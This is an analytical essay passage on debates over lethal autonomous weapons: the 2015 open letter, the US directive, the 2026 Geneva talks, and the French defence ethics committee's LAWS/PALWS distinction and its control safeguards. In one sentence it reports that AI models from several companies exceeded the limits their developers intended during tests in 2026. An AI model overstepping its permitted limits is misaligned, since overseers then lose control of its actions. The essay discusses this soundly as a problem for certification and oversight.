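They draw a clear distinction themselves. For centuries, a soldier aimed at a particular thing and fired. With the weapons described in the letter, someone writes a rule in advance, and whatever matches it becomes the target. This is a real change in how people use force, though landmines were a crude version of it long before AI.

The second objection is that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be especially harmful. The letter called them ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group. Ganascia and colleagues saw no evidence that autonomous weapons would pick out individuals better than a piloted drone does, and added that people who fight dirty wars may not care much about precision. This last remark weakens their objection, because someone who does not mind killing the wrong people can use a very crude rule, and they observe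 that a criterion such as "target is moving" needs no AI.

Third, Ganascia and colleagues argue that the letter's analogies fail. Gunpowder and nuclear weapons increased firepower, while autonomy, in their view, increases only the distance between soldier and target. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of rules replacing aim, where they say the question is not about range. The letter also compared AI researchers with chemists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical weapons. Ganascia and colleagues reply that German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene, and that the ban came from public horror after the First World War. They are right about the history, but the letter claimed only that chemists had broadly supported the agreements banning chemical weapons.

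The fourth is that governments were already discussing a ban, which made the letter somewhat irrelevant.

### Arms race and cheap copies

The letter predicts that an arms race is almost inevitable if any major power pushes ahead with development, and that the weapons will become as common as Kalashnikovs. Ganascia and colleagues find each prediction plausible on its own but the two "jointly implausible". If only major powers can afford the research, the weapons will be too expensive for poor countries and armed groups. Nuclear weapons, for example, started an arms race, but only a few countries have acquired them.

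The argument depends on only major powers being able to develop the weapons, a claim that isn't in the letter. It also equates the cost of inventing a weapon with the cost of copying one. Nuclear weapons stayed rare largely because fissile material is hard to make. The letter's reason for expecting autonomous weapons to spread was that, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare raw materials. The Kalashnikov is a counterexample to the argument, since a superpower developed it for its own army and it then spread around the world. Ganascia and colleagues partly concede the point when they observe that the civilian information technology industry is now ahead of the military.

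Defenders of the letter, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, also argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018 that the weapons are dangerous because so many can be used at once. If no weapon needs its own operator, a few people can launch a great many together, which makes the weapons potential weapons of mass destruction. They were answering a different critic, but their argument directly addresses the objection about firepower. A single quadcopter with a small charge is a weak weapon, but removing the pilot removes one of the main limits on how many can attack together.

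Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney who helped organise the letter, has often pointed to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Lasers are widely used, yet arms companies do not openly sell ones designed to blind people. On this view, a ban can work by keeping a weapon out of catalogues and arsenals, without stopping the underlying technology. The example also weakens Ganascia and colleagues' reply to the precautionary case for a ban. They quote Wallach and Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines* to argue that speculative dangers do not justify halting AI research, but the letter asked states to give up only one use of AI.

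### A forecast and a moratorium

Ganascia and colleagues expected formal difficulties to delay the feared weapons, "perhaps indefinitely". Such a weapon would need a mathematical description of its surroundings, a way to recognise what matters in them, and a test of whether an attack respects the law. Phones that unlocked by face recognition had gone on sale the year before, but the group doubted that software would recognise a face, a uniform or a person carrying a gun. They wrote, "It will be impossible to build a training set."

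Events since then have been closer to the letter's forecast. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that one side had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which their operators could program to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone in that mode. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. Activists have an interest in the threat being real but little reason to play down its spread.

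Much of the automation in the war in Ukraine falls between the letter's categories. A pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself so that jamming cannot stop it. The drone is not an autonomous weapon by the letter's definition, because a person selected the target. Asking about functions, as Tessier does, gives a much better description, because it shows that software does the tracking and the final approach and that the human can no longer call off the attack.

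The forecast was wrong because the difficulties it described are obstacles only to building weapons that can comply with the law. Discrimination and proportionality remain very hard to formalise, and the reported deployments do not show that anyone has done so. An army can field a weapon without solving either problem if it accepts the errors or sends the weapon where it expects no civilians.

The article also wrongly describes US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 of 2012 as a ten-year moratorium on developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and then states, "There is a ban". The directive instead required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and set out which weapons needed special approval.

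Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected, could go through the normal procedures, as could supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The ten years probably come from an administrative clause under which the directive would expire in November 2022 unless renewed. A real moratorium on semi-autonomous weapons would have covered many of the homing missiles American forces rely on.

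The January 2023 revision kept the requirement for human judgment and the senior review, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. It added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviews. It did not ban any type of autonomous weapon either.

Ganascia and colleagues also accuse the signatories of truncating the directive's definition. The full version covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without *further* intervention, including those that an operator can override. It is broader than the letter's wording and includes missile defences that navies had used for decades, so restoring the missing words makes autonomous weapons look less remote. These errors are awkward because Ganascia and colleagues tell scientists in the same article to make sure their knowledge fully justifies their public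 statements.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

The claim that states were already dealing with the matter looks weaker now. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Pressure for binding rules grew in 2026, the deadline UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for opening negotiations. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August that Mirjana Spoljaric of the Red Cross wanted a legally binding instrument. *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (Diemer, 2026) reported that in September 130 states reached an agreement in Geneva that looked like a first success. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed opening negotiations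 at the convention's review conference in November.

Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban, but the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Early on 21 November, the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether the instrument will be binding.

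The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute hosted the 2015 letter, called it an empty agreement. The mandate gives diplomats a text to draft, but the states that resisted a treaty kept their veto over its contents.

Clearer vocabulary would help with the drafting, and Tessier's questions about functions would be a good place to start. But clearer terms would not have removed the main obstacle in November. By these accounts, Russia objected to negotiating at all, and the United States wanted more freedom to develop the weapons.

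### What a human needs in order to decide

Chatila and Tessier's guide, also from 2018, shares whole passages with the article but contains much less about the campaigners. Ganascia and colleagues ask whether the signatories have proved that autonomous weapons are a special danger, whereas Chatila and Tessier put the burden of proof on designers and armies by asking what they would have to establish before using one.

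They start from the demand by several international organisations that a human being should always make the decision to engage a target. They argue that this is meaningful only if the person has sufficient and up-to-date information in all circumstances. They add that somebody must also find out how the information the machine selects and sends affects the person's understanding and decision.

The second condition is less obvious. Suppose a drone sends its operator a close-up of a vehicle labeled "missile launcher" and leaves out the street around it. The operator makes the decision, but the picture the software selected has already largely determined it. In Tessier's experiments with Dehais, replacing the camera view with a short message made most operators hand back control. A designer can use the same technique to correct an operator or to mislead one, and the trust bias CERNA describes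 makes both easier.

The words "in all circumstances" make the first condition demanding. Radio links fail, and in Ukraine both sides jam them. A drone that loses contact must either break off the attack or continue on a decision a human made before the link was lost. If it continues for ten seconds and a child walks up to the target in the fifth second, that decision no longer fits the facts, even though a human really made it.

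In the guide, Chatila and Tessier mostly ask questions about responsibility. They ask who decides what a target looks like and which information the software may ignore, who writes the algorithms, and who checks that the algorithms comply with international agreements and the rules of engagement, especially if the system keeps learning. They cite principles from the IEEE initiative, including foreseeability, traceability and clear identification of the humans responsible. They want learning systems to explain their decisions to operators, who "remain responsible for their implementation".

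This puts a heavy burden on the operator. Someone who sees only what the software selected may be the person least able to notice that it left something out. Tracing would help, because a record of what the screen showed would let an investigator tell whether the operator was reckless or the display was badly designed. But the guide does not cover how to divide responsibility among the operator, the commander who ordered the mission and the engineers.

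Its one explicit call for a prohibition concerns swarms, whose use Chatila and Tessier want to ban because machines that are predictable individually may behave unpredictably together. If each drone can be in ten states, ten drones have ten billion combinations, and each drone's next move depends on what the others do. CERNA's recommendation on predictability would seem to require checking all of those combinations one by one, which nobody could do.

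Russell's concern about numbers also applies to swarms, even perfectly predictable ones. Chatila and Tessier's objection is narrower: swarms are unpredictable. An engineer could reply that even if nobody can predict each drone's path, a designer might still prove that no drone leaves a set area or fires without approval. If such guarantees held under jamming and damage, the case for banning the swarm for being unpredictable would be much weaker.

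## Advice to the French state and to researchers, 2019 to 2026

In April 2019 the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised that "Terminator" would not parade down the Champs-Élysées. France was renouncing lethal autonomous weapons, but the government still had to decide which weapons this covered. Parly inaugurated the Defence Ethics Committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it that day for an opinion on these weapons. Tessier was one of its 18 members, alongside two former chiefs of staff, serving officers, lawyers, doctors and academics.

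The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, dated 29 April 2021, is a collective text, with no record of who drafted which part. Its definition of autonomy closely resembles CERNA's. The members also write that the human cannot be the last resort in every situation, and they mention attentional tunnelling, as Tessier and Dehais had. These ideas were common among roboticists by then, so the resemblance does not show that Tessier wrote those passages.

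### Two kinds of weapon

The committee separates two kinds of weapon with automated decision functions:

- *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (LAWS, in French SALA) are weapons that people have programmed to be able to change their own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for their use. They can also use this programming to compute a decision to act without a situation assessment by command.
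- *Partially autonomous lethal weapon systems* (PALWS, in French SALIA) carry out tasks that command assigns to them after a situation assessment and on its own responsibility, within limits of time and space and under conditions. The tasks may include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. These weapons must also have technical guarantees or built-in features that prevent failures and misuse, and that stop command from giving up its situation assessment or its duty to report.

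"Situation assessment" means something different here than in Tessier's robotics papers. In military doctrine, it is the reasoning by which a commander weighs everything that affects the military situation and decides what to do. A PALWS still uses software to work out what its sensors are detecting.

Suppose a commander studies a valley, concludes that only enemy armour is there, and sends a drone to hunt for tanks in it for half an hour. The drone finds a tank and destroys it without further human approval. The drone is a PALWS, even though the commander never saw the tank. It would be a LAWS if its designers had enabled it to extend the hunt to the next valley on its own.

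### Why France should renounce one and keep the other

The committee gives four reasons for renouncing LAWS. These weapons would break the chain of command and violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to use its armed forces as it needs to. They would also offer no assurance of respect for the law of war, and would be contrary to French military ethics, which the committee sums up as honour, dignity, control of force and humanity. The committee therefore rejects making and exporting LAWS as well as using them.

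The first two reasons fit the definition well, because commanders no longer control a weapon that can rewrite its mission. The other two also apply to some PALWS. To show how hard the law is to program, the committee describes a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. A PALWS assigned to identify and engage targets could encounter the same person, and a time limit would not make the decision easier. The committee also fears an identity crisis in the forces if a machine decides when to open fire. Yet it allows command to assign engagement to a PALWS and sees nothing dishonourable in that, seemingly because it believes soldiers keep their honour as long as one of them has defined the task.

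Most of the 25 recommendations are about keeping PALWS under command. For every mission, command must set the objective, the limits of time and space, the constraints and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must never operate without them (recommendation 6). The chain of command must explicitly approve any new framework the mission needs, however urgent the situation (7). Only the chain of command may cancel a mission under way or change its goals, and command must evaluate the consequences of lethal actions (5). One PALWS may not give another a mission outside the original framework without approval (8).

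In Recommendation 17, the committee calls for mechanisms that guarantee human control, including an emergency shutdown where appropriate. Its examples include a recall order, permanent communication with the machine, and self-destruction if the link is lost. An enemy will try to jam the communication link first. Self-destruction would work without a link, but an enemy could then destroy the weapons by jamming them.

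Recommendation 9 leaves the most to be settled. In it, the committee calls for defining the conditions under which a weapon may learn during a mission and use what it has learned to compute new tasks. The committee acknowledges that such learning could change the rules assigned to that PALWS, or to others, mid-mission. So a weapon can change its own rules without becoming a LAWS if it stays within its framework. The committee would rather postpone additional learning until people can validate the data, and a plain rule requiring this would have been easier to enforce.

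### Testing the distinction

Nine months earlier, two members of parliament, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), had used a broader definition in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*. They define LAWS as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The tank-hunting drone meets that definition, and Phalanx, an American gun system that defends ships, arguably does too. The committee describes Phalanx as detecting, classifying and engaging targets without human intervention once it is in service.

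A few pages later, however, de Ganay and Gouttefarde count only the highest of six levels of automation as LAWS, the one at which a human can regain control only by physically destroying the machine. A drone with a recall button would not qualify. Which weapons France has renounced therefore depends on which of the parliamentary report's two definitions one uses, and the committee's definition is closer to the narrower one.

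The two deputies also quote a 2015 article by Tessier, which describes autonomy as a continuum. At one end a human makes every decision, and at the other the robot performs many functions while the human usually remains able to intervene. The committee on which Tessier sat calls the difference between LAWS and PALWS one "of nature". The two views are compatible if the continuum describes what the machine does and the committee's distinction depends on what command does. But then, of two drones with the same software, one could be classed as a LAWS and the other as a PALWS.

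The committee notes that some experts consider a weapon that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed it to do so. If they are right, France has renounced something impossible. The committee's own account of autonomy largely answers this objection. It writes that behind every program are humans who set the machine's rules, including any that allow it to depart from the others. A person can therefore write a program that changes its targeting criteria, and that person is still the program's author.

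A machine that exceeds its limits when nobody has enabled it to is harder to classify. In 2026, AI models from several companies went beyond the limits their developers had intended for tests, though nobody had programmed them to. A weapon that did this would not be a LAWS under the committee's definition. Principle 5 partly covers this case, because it requires the line between LAWS and PALWS to rest on technical or organisational guarantees against any failure or misuse, as well as on proper use by humans. A weapon that exceeded its limits would have lacked adequate guarantees, so it would not have been a proper PALWS either.

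An army might discover this only after the weapon had fired. The committee mentions certification as one possible guarantee, but does not explain how to certify that a system trained on data will stay within its framework. It also observes that the correlations such a system computes often mean nothing to a human, which makes its results hard to explain.

The committee acknowledges that exceeding its framework could, in exceptional cases, bring an operational advantage, and that a commander might then find it acceptable to do so. It therefore wants safeguards against this built into equipment and procedures. It also argues that France needs partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS) against hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, which arrive too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle alone.

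This is a strong argument for letting a ship defend itself against missiles, but a much weaker one for a drone that searches for vehicles or people, because a human often has time to look at the target first. The committee recognises that the public may find a targeted killing harder to accept than a response to an attack, but its definition of PALWS permits both.

According to the trade publication ActuIA, the ministry first responded by condemning any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons and promising to study the rest of the opinion. France had already renounced such weapons.

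### Who answers for the machine

Under Principle 2, humans must always be responsible for designing, deploying and using these weapons. The committee writes that a PALWS is a thing, so responsibility cannot be assigned to it. In Recommendation 11, it asks for a formal chain of responsibility from the weapon's definition and design through testing to use.

To show why, the committee imagines a system like Phalanx destroying an aircraft that was not hostile. Investigators would have to ask who chose to deploy the system there, whether that person knew an error was possible, and whether the designers had documented the risk. Chatila and Tessier's guide had left open how responsibility should be divided. The committee at least wants the division written down in advance, though it says this would not bind a court.

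A written division of responsibility does not guarantee that anyone is at fault when people are killed. The designers may have documented a small risk, the commander may have accepted it reasonably, and the operator may have followed the rules. Someone would still have to answer for the deaths, but a criminal court might find nobody guilty. The principle rightly rules out blaming the machine, but it does not settle what the humans owe when each has acted properly.

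### The 2025 opinion on military AI

The 2021 opinion left out software that only helps people decide. The committee addressed such software in its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* of January 2025. Its president, Bernard Pêcheur, gave that date at a hearing in December 2025, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025).

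One of the committee's examples is DeMAIA, a system for the crew of the Griffon armoured vehicle, who have trouble following six cameras at once. It detects people and equipment up to three kilometres away and draws a red rectangle around them. DeMAIA does not fire, but it directs the crew's attention, and they may look less carefully at anything without a rectangle.

The committee recommends that commanders be able to raise or lower the automation of some functions as circumstances change. This resembles authority sharing, except that only command and its delegates, not the software, can change who does what.

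The committee says soldiers should also learn to detect when an AI function is degraded, contaminated or inadequate, so that they know when to take back control. They should keep practising their basic skills so that they can fight without AI. Pizziol and colleagues' experiment with pilots is a reason not to expect too much of such training. The committee also asks for ergonomic studies under real operating conditions, which could reveal a confusing display before soldiers have to compensate for it.

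It now lists the people whose responsibilities must be clear: manufacturers, programmers, users, supervisors, decision-makers and the annotators who label training data. Including annotators makes sense, because a wrong label can teach a system to mistake a tractor for a tank. But a longer list may make it easier for each person on it to blame someone else.

The committee considers it legitimate for soldiers to doubt the system's output and to decide differently. It also wants the software to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a decision-maker is overloaded and doubting is hardest. At the December hearing, the deputy José Gonzalez asked what happens to a soldier's responsibility when there is no time to doubt or verify. Pêcheur replied that a "red button" would not be enough, because operations may move too fast for anyone to press it. Pêcheur added that human responsibility meant strict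 subordination to the commander's assessment, with a duty to report, and that systems must never exceed the framework for which people had programmed them.

Pêcheur's approach is realistic, but it moves human control from the shot to the orders given beforehand. The information that Chatila and Tessier required for a human decision must therefore be good enough when the commander sets the framework, and remain so until the weapon fires.

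Pêcheur announced that the next opinion of the Comité d'éthique de la défense would concern high-intensity combat. The committee still listed Tessier as a member in 2025. Members serve three-year terms, renewable once, and the second group took office in March 2023, so her membership should have ended around March 2026 unless the ministry extended it.

### Civilian committees and research ethics

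Much of Tessier's civilian advisory work took place on the pilot committee CNPEN, and it has continued since that committee was replaced. According to the CCNE (2024), CNPEN began in December 2019 and produced nine opinions, some jointly with the bioethics committee, before a permanent committee succeeded it in May 2024. The Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025) appointed Tessier to the permanent committee on the research minister's proposal. It misspelt the name as "Teissier", but the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (2025) spelt it correctly five days later.

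CNPEN's opinions, like the defence committee's, are collective. Tessier presented the one on "autonomous" vehicles, with the adjective in quotation marks, at a workshop in Toulouse in June 2022. CNPEN also published a book that year, *Pour une éthique du numérique*, which Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022) coordinated.

The UNESCO recommendation that Tessier helped to draft is also a collective text, and member states negotiated its final wording. It states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The French definition of PALWS is compatible with this only if the commander makes the life-and-death decision by setting the framework. In the example of the valley, that would mean deciding to kill a tank crew before anyone knew they were there. Artillery crews have long fired at targets they cannot see, but people choose those targets.

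Much of Tessier's work for researchers has been about teaching, including CERNA's group on doctoral training and the ethics workshops at ONERA. In both its opinions, the defence committee wants work on military AI to continue and asks the researchers doing it to consider where their results might lead. In 2025 the committee added that research programmes should start without prohibitions, because French forces need to know what an enemy might use even if ethics prevents them from using it themselves.

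The need to understand a weapon is a good reason to study it, but the results can also help someone build one. If no topic is off limits at the start, it must be possible to stop a project later on ethical grounds, and the committee does not say who would stop it.

### The lecture of March 2026

Tessier (2026) took a firmer view of what ethics is for in *Éthique et intelligence artificielle*, a public lecture on 28 March 2026 that is known from a summary by Henri Parlier and Françoise Lafont. She argued that ethical reflection should accompany a technology from the start, and that it may lead people to conclude that they should not do something they can do, as most countries have concluded about human cloning. She described ethics as the reasoning by which people, often together, look for the fairest decision in a particular situation, whereas laws and professional codes lay down rules.

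The phrases "ethical AI" and "ethical robot" are therefore misleading, because ethics belongs to human deliberation and not to objects. ETHICAA's members had insisted on much the same in 2018, though Tessier's best-known paper from that project is titled *Embedded ethics*. Someone who calls a system ethical may only mean that it behaves acceptably, which people can test. But the word does harm when a buyer takes it to mean that no further deliberation is needed.

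The lecture also dealt with chatbots that imitate the dead, using their messages and other digital traces. These chatbots had already been the subject of a tutorial in 2022. They raise questions about consent, dignity and grief even when they are polite and accurate. For example, the dead person may never have agreed to be imitated.

The account of how chatbots work is less convincing. According to the summary, chatbots produce standardised answers based on statistical averages, which could make people's writing and thinking more alike. Language models do compute probabilities, but they do not average texts. They generate one continuation after another, each depending on everything written so far, and developers train many of them further by rewarding correct solutions. In 2026, systems built on such models proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Averaging existing texts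 could not have produced these proofs, because the texts did not contain them. The description was already out of date at the time of the lecture, although the most striking of these results came later.

Neither the warning about uniformity nor the lecture's concern about skills depends on that description. If millions of people use a few models that developers have trained towards similar preferences, their writing may well converge. Tessier accepts that experts can benefit from chatbots if they check the results, but warns that automation may weaken expertise and reduce the demand for beginners. More capable systems make this problem worse, because their remaining errors are harder to spot. Software can now check a mathematical proof line by line, but it cannot do the same for most of the work that beginners used to learn on, such as legal briefs or engineering reports.
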